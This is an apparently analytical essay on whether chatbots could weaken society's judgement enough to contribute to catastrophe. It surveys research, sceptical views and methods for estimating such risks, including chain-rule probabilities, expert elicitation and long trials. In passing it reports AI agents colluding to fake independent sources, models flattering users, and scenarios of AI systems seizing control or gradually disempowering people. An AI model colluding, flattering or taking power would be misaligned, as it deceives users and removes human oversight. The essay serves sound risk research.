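The second claim matters most for epistemic degradation. If disinformation and a pandemic would each do 10 units of damage alone but 35 together, the interaction accounts for the extra 15. Bales's main reason to expect such an interaction is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Frequent emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Wealthy elites could escape the worst effects and lose interest in fixing them.

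Finally, disinformation could leave people with false beliefs or make them distrust accurate sources, at a time when rapid change already made it hard to stay informed. People would then struggle to agree on what the problem was, let alone what to do about it. But when Bales finished the paper in February 2025, he thought that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results so far, and that this could change as AI improved.

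Poor judgement plays a part in each of Bales's main routes to catastrophe. Disinformation could leave institutions unable to stop a few companies or states from gaining extreme power. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, a process known as gradual disempowerment, and be unable to work out what had gone wrong. Or AI systems could seize control of a society too confused to recognise the danger or agree on a response. He mentions pandemics and nuclear war only in a footnote, as another way reduced capacity could end in catastrophe. He therefore offers more support for the idea that weaker judgement would make AI disasters worse than for the broader idea that it would make all disasters worse.

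He doesn't claim that any of this is likely. He compares his work to NASA's planning for a space mission, which considers failures plausible enough to prepare for, even if no one expects them. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but it doesn't provide any of the numbers needed for the risk-factor sum.

Yang and colleagues look more closely at how judgement could deteriorate through persuasion, cognitive offloading and feedback loops, which they argue probably amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking claims is easier to persuade, and may then repeat a false claim online, where other AI systems learn it and pass it on to people who have also stopped checking. Yang and colleagues think feedback loops already make ideas more alike and could eventually fragment them. Either could hamper a society's response to a crisis, because people who think alike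 may all overlook the right answer and people whose ideas have fragmented may fail to agree on it.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes two more ways AI could make it harder for people to judge what is true. AI agents could collude to produce material that seems to come from several independent sources, so a careful reader who checked three websites would find the same falsehood on all of them. There could also be too much new information, or information too complex, for people to verify. In some fields, people might then depend completely on AI systems as experts because nobody else understood the subject.

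The danger of such loops depends on their strength. If each cycle produces half as much new harm as the one before, the total approaches twice the initial harm. At 90%, it approaches ten times, and at 100% or more it grows without limit. Bales similarly argues that loops are especially worrying when the intensification fades slowly or not at all. But neither he nor Kasirzadeh gives a figure for the strength of any loop, so we can't tell from their work whether one would cause a serious nuisance or a catastrophe.

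Kasirzadeh co-wrote the 30-author paper by Yang and colleagues, so their support for compounding risk is not entirely independent of hers. Another co-author, Elizabeth Seger, had previously worked with colleagues on epistemic security, which means protecting the ways a society produces, shares and assesses information so that it can still make well-informed decisions in an emergency. This protection has to cover the whole chain from evidence to decision, because an accurate chatbot is of little help if officials can't tell that it is accurate, or if the public doesn't believe the officials. Yang and colleagues present the decline of these capacities as a risk, not a forecast, and call for changes to AI design and to institutions before it happens.

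### When people stop believing reliable sources

Much of the harm in these scenarios comes from too little trust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people find it so hard to tell what is true that they stop trying. It argues that fact-checking and peer review are too slow to keep up with the amount of material AI can generate. People could also lose faith in fact-checkers and reviewers as the need for them grows.

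An epidemic shows how much this could matter. Suppose each infected person passes a virus to 1.5 others on average, and people who follow official advice pass it on half as often. If 80% of people follow the advice, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. If only 50% do, each case leads to 1.125 and the outbreak grows. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection brings about 350 new cases in the first society and 3,250 in the second. The outbreak grows in the second society even if nobody there believes anything false about the virus, because half the population disregards accurate advice.

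The example also makes it more credible that harms interact. A loss of trust that would be regrettable in an ordinary year can determine whether an epidemic spreads. But it would make little difference if the virus were so infectious that it spread even when everyone followed the advice, or so mild that it hardly mattered. The effect of poorer judgement therefore varies greatly between hazards, and a single figure such as "a tenth" does not show this variation.

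The same person can trust one source too much and another too little, as when a patient believes a chatbot's wrong answer over a doctor's right one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also warns that AI may displace human authorities because it is always available and seems expert. A campaign that taught people to be suspicious of everything they read might protect them from chatbots' errors, but it could also make them suspicious of the health service. Warnings would therefore have to help people tell good sources from bad ones, which is much harder than making them more doubtful in general.

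### Benefits, and what nobody has measured

Bales leaves the benefits of AI out of his model because he wants to understand the worst scenarios, in which he expects harm to outweigh benefit. He discusses cyberattacks, for instance, but not whether AI might help defenders more than attackers. He acknowledges that a full assessment would have to consider whether the benefits would prevent the harms. He thinks it plausible that they wouldn't, but doesn't argue for this.

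This is a reasonable choice for a study of how things could go wrong, but it leaves open whether AI will make judgement worse or better overall. In an article on how AI could affect people's ability to work out what is true, Forethought sees huge potential for AI to help them do so and make good decisions. It also sees a risk that AI will make the world harder to understand without anyone intending this, and a further risk that malicious actors will use it to cause confusion. Feedback loops could reinforce improvement as well as decline. For example, people who make better decisions may choose better tools for making the next ones.

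The epidemic example can also show how trust in a chatbot might help. Suppose 50% of people follow the official advice, and a chatbot persuades another 20% by giving them the same advice in terms they accept. Each case then leads to an average of 0.975 new ones, and the outbreak begins to shrink, even if those people trust the chatbot more than it deserves. Over-trust does harm when the source is wrong, so how much it weakens the response to a disaster depends on how often chatbots are wrong about the things that matter in a disaster.

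One harm can also reduce the risk of another. Bales mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that could prevent other harms. He also considers whether a polycrisis would make people more wary of an AI takeover, but doubts that this wariness would make up for their reduced ability to respond. He may be right, but he gives no measurement that would settle the question.

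Measurements are scarce partly because researchers tend to examine AI risks separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies them separately, but acknowledges that real risks are far more interconnected. Its example is an AI race that leads an authoritarian regime to launch a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. This shows how one risk could lead to another, but not how often it would.

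Expert surveys have the same limitation. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of AI risks and the likelihood of catastrophic harm from each. They put the likelihood at 16.6% for competition between developers and between states (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). Competition is dangerous largely because it encourages developers to release unsafe systems, which can cause catastrophes that also belong under other risks. Adding up the likelihoods would therefore count some catastrophes more than once. The ratings also don't measure how much one risk increases another.

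Researchers could ask experts to estimate the chance that a new pandemic would kill 100 million people if trust in accurate health advice stayed as it is, and the chance if that trust fell by half. Dividing the second estimate by the first would give the proportional rise that the risk-factor sum requires. The result would still be an opinion, but critics could compare it with what happened in past epidemics, where trust in health advice differed from place to place. They would have to account for places with more trust often having better hospitals.

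## The view that the danger is overstated

Sceptics doubt that chatbots' mistakes will add up to a catastrophe. Some point to earlier alarms about misinformation that proved exaggerated, and others note the poor quality of the sources chatbots replace. Some expect competition to reward truthful chatbots. Others object to starting from the worst conceivable outcome, arguing that it distracts from problems researchers could study now.

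### Earlier alarms about misinformation

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound, would have at most a modest effect on how plentiful, persuasive or well targeted misinformation is. They thought many commentators had exaggerated the danger when ChatGPT became popular by predicting that the technology would overwhelm accurate information with convincing falsehoods.

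On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and supply hardly matters. Falsehoods were already abundant and free, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users consumed most of the misinformation, often because they were strong partisans or distrusted institutions. AI can produce more falsehoods for this group, but their time to read them is limited.

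AI can also help reporters, so falsehoods that it makes more persuasive would have to compete with better journalism. Suppose someone reads 100 articles a month, two of them misleading. If AI makes accurate articles 5% more appealing and the person reads 5% more of them, that adds 4.9 accurate articles. To add as many misleading articles, AI would have to make them 245% more appealing, which is 49 times the increase for accurate ones. Simon, Altay and Mercier put the necessary ratio at between 20 and 100, and know of no argument for expecting such an imbalance.

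As for tailoring, they note that political advertising has small effects whether or not it targets particular people, and that reaching an audience costs more than writing the message. They also note that the language models of 2023 had no direct information about their users, but this is less true now because some chatbots remember earlier conversations.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects people had feared did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In a large survey the paper cites, 86% of AI researchers had been significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. A preprint, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), also predicts that the effects will be smaller than feared. It expects that most people will continue to follow little political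 news and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

False material can still influence people once they read it. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants altogether, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning participants beforehand made them trust AI-generated information less in general but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence, while correcting the article afterwards did. The sceptical argument therefore depends mainly on people rarely coming across such material.

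Simon, Altay and Mercier mention chatbots' own errors but leave them largely outside their commentary, because they see no clear way for mistakes by well-intentioned users to spread and endanger society. But when hundreds of millions of people put their questions to the same system, its mistakes can reach many of them without spreading from person to person. These people want accurate answers, so their lack of interest in falsehoods doesn't protect them from its errors.

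The argument thus weakens the assumption that AI will lead many more people to hold false beliefs, but mostly for deliberate misinformation and in wealthy democracies, where Simon, Altay and Mercier found most of their evidence. A quiet election year is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time. Still, Simon, Altay and Mercier warn that excessive talk of misinformation can make people distrust accurate news.

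### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot makes someone's beliefs worse depends on where they would otherwise have looked. Suppose a person reads 100 health claims on social media, of which 60 are true. They are suspicious and reject 25 of the 40 false claims, but also 10 of the true ones, which leaves them with 50 true beliefs and 15 false ones. If they instead got 100 claims from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and believed them all, they would have 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones, despite being less critical.

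The best-known evidence that chatbots can improve beliefs comes from a study of people who believed conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated their confidence in it. Each participant then had a three-round written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The researchers instructed the model to argue against some participants' theories by answering the evidence they had given. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

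Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average among those who had discussed it, and the effect was just as large two months later. A fall of that size would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so the typical believer became less sure but still believed it, though about a quarter ended up below the midpoint. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

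A follow-up, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), found that the conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human. This suggests that the effect came mainly from the arguments and didn't require any special trust in machines.

These experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers tell it to correct a particular falsehood. In ordinary use, the user chooses the subject and often the slant of the question, and may never ask about the belief that needs correcting.

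The results are also some evidence against the claim that people are hard to persuade. If three exchanges can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory for two months, a chatbot might be able to strengthen a false belief by similar means. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in New Zealand called the technique a "double-edged sword" for this reason. Sceptics could reply that accurate arguments persuade better than false ones. If they don't, the evidence that chatbots can correct people is also a reason to doubt that people are too stubborn for chatbots to mislead.

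Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026) that social media shifted influence from experts to the public and gave popular but mistaken ideas a larger audience. He describes chatbots as a "technocratising force" that shifts influence back to experts, in a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026). Williams also thinks chatbots may be better than human experts at changing minds, because they can answer each person's doubts without becoming impatient or condescending. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times has made a similar argument, using data from an American election survey.

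Some people already use chatbots to check what they read on social media. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reports that users of X (formerly Twitter) ask the chatbot Grok thousands of times a day whether a claim is true. One user learned that Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were not trying to eliminate livestock by 2030. A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter suggests that this could matter because much of the work of finding out what is true is tracing claims to their sources and looking for the best arguments on each side, and AI makes this tedious work much easier.

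AI might also help people reason together. Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study an issue and make recommendations, typically have only 50 to 200 members. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that language models could extend such discussions to thousands of people by summarising contributions, translating between languages and finding points of agreement. It also argues that people should still make the judgements themselves.

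Williams calls his own thesis highly speculative and says it rests mainly on his own use of chatbots, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*. In Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, he concedes that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that drawing everyone towards it may reduce the diversity of ideas. Roper adds that a few companies control the models, and that models sometimes misrepresent expert opinion because they also learn from the prejudices in their training data. He also cites a report that Google has begun testing a feature that rewrites the headlines of published news stories. If AI alters the evidence before readers see it, checking the original becomes harder.

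The most serious difficulty for this view is that a source can improve beliefs on average while making its remaining errors more dangerous. Matthews, whose argument Williams builds on, observes in *Pro-social media* that the leading chatbots give similar answers to the same questions, and calls them a converging kind of media. American television news was converging too. Mewayz's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* recalls that the networks of the 1960s relied heavily on official sources and fostered broad agreement about basic facts. The networks also helped the government wage a war "in the name of lies".

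Suppose five governments each consult a different adviser about a new virus, and each adviser has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. All five governments will be wrong together in about one case in 3,000. If they all switch to the same chatbot, which is wrong 5% of the time, each government will make a quarter as many mistakes. But all five will now be wrong together in one case in 20.

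Chatbots could therefore have a positive effect on average and still carry a small risk of disaster. Williams's argument and the evidence from Costello and colleagues count against the assumption that relying on chatbots will leave people with worse beliefs overall. They don't weaken the assumption that many people will make the same mistake at once, and the convergence that Williams and Matthews describe makes that assumption more plausible.

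### Will the market reward the truth?

Companies have commercial reasons to make chatbots accurate. As Williams points out in a passage Roper quotes, they hope to earn enormous sums by selling expert-level intelligence. A product that gives partisan or false answers is worth less to its buyers, and it could also damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Social media companies, by contrast, earn money by holding people's attention, and a false but exciting post may hold it very well.

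Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take a similar view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what might happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. They worry about extremely persuasive AI, ideologies that spread like viruses, and people ignoring important new ideas. But they expect AI to help people check facts and forecast events, and they think its overall effect on reasoning will probably be positive, partly because users will prefer honest and truthful models. A system that forecasts well where the results are known could also earn trust on more controversial questions.

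One objection is that users can't choose a truthful chatbot if they can't tell which one is truthful. Suppose two chatbots answer the same 1,000 questions, and users eventually learn the right answers to 800.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that users discover (800 questions) | 16 | 32 |
| Errors that users never discover (200 questions) | 40 | 10 |
| All errors | 56 | 42 |

Users choose chatbot A because they see half as many errors from it, although it makes a third more errors in total. In this example, competition rewards accuracy only where someone can check it. A company might even improve its competitive position by spending its whole budget on the 800 questions that can be checked.

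The example assumes that a chatbot can be better at questions users can check and much worse at those they can't. Often the same improvements will help with both, so users who choose a chatbot for its answers to checkable questions will also get the better one for the rest. Users also don't have to do all the checking themselves. A specialist who finds a serious error can publicise it, and Moorhouse has argued that it will always be possible, if laborious, to examine a source's reasoning and warn others when it is bad.

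Moorhouse also thinks people tend to get things right when mistakes would affect their own lives. Someone can be wrong about the age of the Earth without suffering for it, but not about which side of the road to drive on. This is reassuring for many everyday questions, but less so for the questions that matter most in a global disaster. A mistaken belief about nuclear deterrence does almost no harm to the individual voter who holds it, but could do great harm if fifty million voters share it.

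Users may also prefer validation to challenge, as Enríquez and colleagues point out, and models' tendency to flatter their users suggests that companies could profit from this preference. Advertising could strengthen that incentive, since it rewards companies for holding users' attention. A good track record also takes time to build. If AI changed the world as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, a system's success on last year's questions might be weak evidence of how far to trust it on this year's.

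Competition gives some reason to doubt that errors would go uncorrected for long, especially when users can quickly tell that an answer was wrong. If a chatbot gets train times wrong, its users will notice the same day and may switch to another. But a chatbot that gives slightly bad advice about preventing dementia might keep its users for thirty years unless a study reveals the error.

### Starting from the worst case

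The remaining objection concerns what researchers and governments should pay attention to. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic writing on existential risk from AI to identify its assumptions. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 results. After they removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit their criteria, at least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

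They describe a fragmented literature that makes many bold claims, often with little support. Some papers assume runaway growth in AI capabilities or offer speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Many describe AI in human terms, for instance as something that will acquire consciousness or a will of its own. Few examine the infrastructure AI depends on, the power of the companies that own it, or how people and politicians might respond.

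Bareis and colleagues use an idea from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann to explain how such speculation gains force. A writer begins with "if this happens, then that will follow", and the discussion soon turns entirely to what follows, without anyone asking how likely the "if" was. A paper on chatbots could do this by supposing that people lose the ability to check what chatbots tell them, then discussing only the collapse of civilisation that would follow.

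Bareis and colleagues think this habit hinders efforts to regulate the harm AI does now. They want researchers to focus less on the maximum possible harm and more on how AI is embedded in society, because any future catastrophe would have to grow out of those conditions. *AI as Social Technology* similarly argues that grand predictions of artificial general intelligence, including utopian ones, are more likely to mislead clever people than to guide public action.

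It is less clear how far the criticism applies to misplaced trust. The review is about AI escaping human control, and its search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI". Much of the work on lock-in through chatbots appeared after September 2024. Kasirzadeh and Bales also do some of what the review asks for by focusing on institutions, but they give no figures, so the complaint about thin support could still apply to them.

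Dramatic predictions about AI may also underestimate how slowly organisations adopt it. Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, summarises an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that practical obstacles slow the adoption of new technology. He gives the example that practically no publisher has started using AI to translate its books, though one might have expected publishers to do so as soon as the technology was good enough. If health ministries and armies are equally slow, there will be more time to find errors in AI systems before important decisions depend on those systems. However, individual officials can use chatbots to draft memos before their ministry adopts the technology.

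This objection challenges the decision to give a catastrophe so much weight before anyone has good evidence for the steps that would lead to it, rather than any particular assumption about chatbots or their users. The usual defence is that risk equals the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a large enough loss deserves attention even if it is unlikely. With eight billion lives at stake, a probability of one in a thousand gives an expected loss of eight million lives, while one in a million gives 8,000. When nobody can say which probability is closer to the truth, the result depends largely on a guess.

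Studying elaborate catastrophe scenarios can take money away from work on present harms, but much of the useful research would serve both purposes. For example, a hospital could insert known errors into a chatbot's advice during a training exercise and count how many its doctors notice. The result would benefit patients even if a global catastrophe were impossible, and it would give anyone estimating the chance of one a number to use.

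## The assumptions a catastrophe needs, and how to estimate them

Two people can both think a catastrophe unlikely for completely different reasons. One may expect societies to correct chatbots' errors quickly, while the other doubts that the errors will ever influence a decision about nuclear weapons. Evidence that would change one person's mind might mean nothing to the other, so it makes sense to judge each assumption separately. For shared false beliefs to lead directly to an existential catastrophe, six things have to be true:

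1. People and institutions form many of their important beliefs through chatbots.
2. They over-trust chatbots, and go on doing so after experience of wrong answers.
3. The errors are correlated, meaning that many people or systems make the same mistakes together, so the mistakes don't cancel out.
4. The errors reach decisions with catastrophic stakes, such as how to respond to a pandemic or a suspected nuclear attack.
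5. Rival sources, institutions and better AI models fail to correct the errors in time.
6. Nobody can undo the result.

If everything except the permanence holds, the result could still be a global catastrophe.

An assumption has to be worded precisely before anyone can estimate its probability. For example, "people form important beliefs through chatbots" could mean that half of all adults ask one first when they fall seriously ill, or that most governments use one to draft their crisis plans. Someone might give the first an 80% chance of coming true by 2040 and the second a 10% chance.

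An estimate also needs a comparison with a world without chatbots, because societies have always shared some dangerous false beliefs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts with a baseline, the risk when people make little or no use of AI, and then estimates how much AI adds. If the chance of some disaster this century is 3% with chatbots and 2.5% without them, chatbots add half a percentage point. If the chance with chatbots is instead 2%, they reduce the risk by half a point, even if they also spread many errors.

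### What the risk-factor view can drop

People who see weaker judgement as a risk factor for other disasters need less to be true.

| Assumption | Needed for the direct route? | Needed if chatbots only make other disasters worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Important beliefs form through chatbots | Yes | Yes, at least among people whose choices matter in the crisis |
| Over-trust persists | Yes | Not always: lost skills or distrust of good sources could also do the damage |
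| Errors are correlated | Yes | No: people who make different errors may also fail to agree on a response |
| Errors reach catastrophic decisions | Yes | Only by spoiling the response to some other hazard |
| Correction fails | Yes, for as long as it takes to cause permanent loss | Only for as long as the crisis lasts |
| Nobody can undo the result | Yes | The disaster has to be permanent, but the false beliefs don't |

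They have to assume instead that another hazard strikes and that better judgement would have made a real difference to it, as in the earlier calculation of added risk.

People who fear lock-in rely most on the assumption that errors won't be corrected. Those who see over-trust as a risk factor can accept that most false beliefs fade. Sceptics mostly doubt that over-trust will persist and that errors will go uncorrected. Dan Williams mainly disputes that the beliefs people come to share through chatbots would be worse than the ones they replace.

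### Multiplying the chances

If A₁ to A₆ stand for the six assumptions, the chance that all of them are true is

P(A₁ and … and A₆) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ if A₁) × P(A₃ if A₁ and A₂) × … × P(A₆ if A₁ to A₅)

This is the chain rule for conditional probabilities. Each number after the first is the chance that an assumption holds if all the earlier ones do. The table shows the result when all these numbers are equal. Its figures are illustrations, not estimates.

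| Chance of each link | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.0064% |

Someone who is 90% sure of every step should put the odds of the whole chain close to even. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering the probability of every step from 0.9 to 0.2, a factor of 4.5, lowers the final probability by a factor of about 8,300.

The chain can help researchers decide what to study. Revising a link's probability from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the result by only about 6%, while revising one from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the result to a tenth of what it was.

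The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which concerns advanced AI systems that gain power over people. He gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Carlsmith doesn't want readers to rely heavily on these numbers, but he thinks they communicate more than a phrase such as "significant risk" and make it easier to disagree productively.

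### What distorts the result

The chain rule is always true, but people often put the wrong numbers into it by treating links as independent when they share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one company comes to dominate the market for chatbots. If it does, each of the six links has a 90% chance of holding, because everyone uses the same system and few rivals remain to correct it. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each link then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But the chance that all six hold is about 27%, because when one link holds, the others are more likely to hold too.

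*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models assume independence and rarely justify it. Doing better is laborious because six links form 15 pairs that might be related, and ten links form 45.

Dependence between the assumptions can also make catastrophe less likely. The more harmful a chatbot's errors are, the sooner people may notice them and stop trusting it. Over-trust and disastrous errors might then each be fairly likely but rarely occur together.

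Another mistake is to forget the routes that the chain leaves out. Carlsmith points out that a conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false, so the product is a lower bound. Sienicki and Sienicki show one way to include a missing route:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss if catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

The last term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, one catastrophe in 50 causes permanent loss, and gradual loss has a 0.5% chance, the total chance of permanent loss is 0.7%. Counting only catastrophes would give 0.2% and miss most of the risk.

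Murray and colleagues' method can account for unmodelled routes through a leak term, but they set it to zero for simplicity. Including such routes, though, can inflate the estimate. A pessimist could list ten of them, give each a 1% chance because anything lower feels overconfident, and arrive at nearly 10% without evidence for any.

People are also reluctant to give a link a very high or very low probability. If someone adds four more links and gives each of them 0.5 as well, the estimated chance of the same catastrophe falls from 1.6% to 0.1%, even if the new links are almost certain to hold. This reluctance can also make the estimate too high. If the real chance that errors reach a nuclear decision is one in a thousand, a forecaster who writes down 0.2 to seem open-minded has overstated it by a factor of 200.

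Finally, forecasters may judge a link as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. They should estimate the chance that institutions fail to correct a serious error in a world where doctors and journalists already over-trust the same few chatbots, and where their shared errors have already reached governments. Someone thinking of today's hospitals and newspapers might answer 10%, when the answer for that world might be 50%. Such a world is hard to imagine properly, because anyone surprised by the first four steps should also doubt the general outlook that made them seem unlikely.

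One safeguard is to also estimate the overall probability directly, then investigate any difference. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, estimated the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. Their median estimates for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. This doesn't prove that they made a mistake, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the group's median overall estimate. But with a fivefold difference between them, neither figure is very precise.

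The whole argument might also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability if the calculation is sound. The full sum is

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at 0.0064%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then about 0.056%, nearly nine times the original estimate, and most of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. Someone could use the same formula to get an alarming answer for almost anything by choosing a high enough risk for that case, so that figure needs evidence too.

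### Experts, pathway models and simulations

Where data are scarce, researchers often use structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting experts' judgements. Murray and colleagues use one called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them, and the researchers combine the revised numbers. For each quantity, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

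To test their review process, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one person, in a field with a long record of real attacks. Nobody has similar experience of a civilisation losing its ability to correct mistakes, so elicitation can show what informed people believe about that risk and where they disagree, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

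Experts may also need to work part-time for up to a month to complete a single risk model, so some researchers have tried using language models in their place. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the systems producing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. The problem is especially awkward here, since the risk being estimated is that people trust such systems too much.

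A causal pathway model sets out the events that lead to a disaster and gives each one a probability. Engineers build a fault tree by working backwards from the disaster to its possible causes, and an event tree by working forwards from an initial failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study used both in 1975 to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) lists earlier research that applied both to a takeover by superintelligent AI. A Bayesian network is more flexible, because its arrows can run from one cause to several events. Researchers can use it to represent how one company's dominance raises the probability of wide use, correlated errors and weak correction.

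Murray and colleagues combine these techniques and have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks. They also intend it for harmful manipulation, which is closer to the subject of chatbots and belief. But they don't claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, and much of the harm from misplaced trust would probably be of this kind.

Feedback loops are particularly hard to model. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so it can't directly represent a chatbot and its users strengthening each other's beliefs. Modellers can get round this by adding a separate copy of each event for every year, but they then have many more numbers to estimate. Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants doubted whether extra detail is worth having when the data are poor, because it can make a result look more accurate than it is.

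Nobody can check these models against the disasters they describe. Insurers can compare a flood risk model with flood records, but no such records exist for the collapse of civilisation. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If one model gives a risk of 1% and another gives 0.01%, neither estimate deserves much confidence. But if, in both, keeping an independent source of medical advice would reduce the risk more than any other measure, that agreement is useful.

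Feedback is easier to study in simulations. Researchers give simulated people rules for forming beliefs and observe how those beliefs change, as Qiu and colleagues did with lock-in. This can help them identify which behaviour matters most. For example, if lock-in disappears whenever simulated users compare what the chatbot tells them with their own observations, researchers have good reason to find out how often real users do so. They can't learn that from the simulation, even if language models play the people.

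### Long trials

Some effects of chatbots may appear only after months of use, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) includes gradual changes in users' perspectives among them. But *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) says that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. It also argues that longer studies tend to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it.

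A better trial would randomly assign people to use a chatbot for a year or to do without one. The researchers would occasionally insert a harmless error into the chatbot's answers to see whether users got better at spotting errors. At the end, they would take the chatbot away and test everyone's judgement. If each participant faced one error, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65% in the share who caught it, at the 5% significance level. They would also struggle to keep the control group away from chatbots, and the company might replace the chatbot's model halfway through.

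Existing studies show why the design matters. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every experimental group rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, so the differences between the groups can't explain the increase. Participants may have come to over-trust the chatbot, or they may have learned what it was good at, and ratings alone can't show which. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed conversations for a month. Agreement with the AI rose from a little over 20% to 28.5%, while participants' independent thinking didn't measurably change. Both results concern habits that could matter for the risk, but a month is short compared with the decades over which a society might lose a skill.

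Even a perfect trial of individuals would miss some of the effects on society. People in the control group would still read news and see doctors influenced by chatbots, so comparing the groups would not reveal those shared effects. Researchers could learn more about how institutions respond by assigning whole hospitals or towns to each group, but they can't run a controlled trial on the whole world.

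### Outages and staggered adoption

When a chatbot suddenly stops working, researchers can see how people manage without it. Suppose prescribing errors rise from 4% to 7% during an outage at hospitals that use the chatbot, and from 4% to 5% at similar hospitals that don't. The one-point rise at the other hospitals probably has another cause, such as a busy week, which leaves two of the three points as the effect of losing the chatbot.

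An outage can reveal that people depend on a chatbot, but it can't by itself show that they trust it too much. Doctors, for example, might make more mistakes without a chatbot because it was accurate and they were right to rely on it. A short outage also can't distinguish doctors who have lost a skill from those who need a day to get used to working without help.

Staggered adoption allows a longer comparison. If hospitals introduce the same chatbot in different years, researchers can compare early adopters with hospitals still waiting. They have to check that outcomes in both groups were changing in similar ways before adoption, because well-run hospitals may adopt new tools first. They also have to start early, because no comparison group is left once every hospital has adopted the chatbot. The effects that take longest to appear will therefore be the hardest to measure.

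### Monitoring and exercises with wrong advice

Regular monitoring could show whether a society is becoming more vulnerable. Useful indicators would include how often people consult an independent source, how similar the errors of different chatbots are, and how long serious errors go uncorrected. If several of these steadily worsened, that would be a reason to raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, though none of them gives that probability.

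A rise in reported errors is hard to interpret, because chatbots may have become worse or people may have become better at noticing errors. Researchers could plant harmless errors to measure what share monitors catch. If monitors catch 40 of 100 planted errors and also find 200 real ones, there are probably about 500 real errors in total. This works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The true number might be higher, because the most worrying errors seem plausible to everybody, including the monitors.

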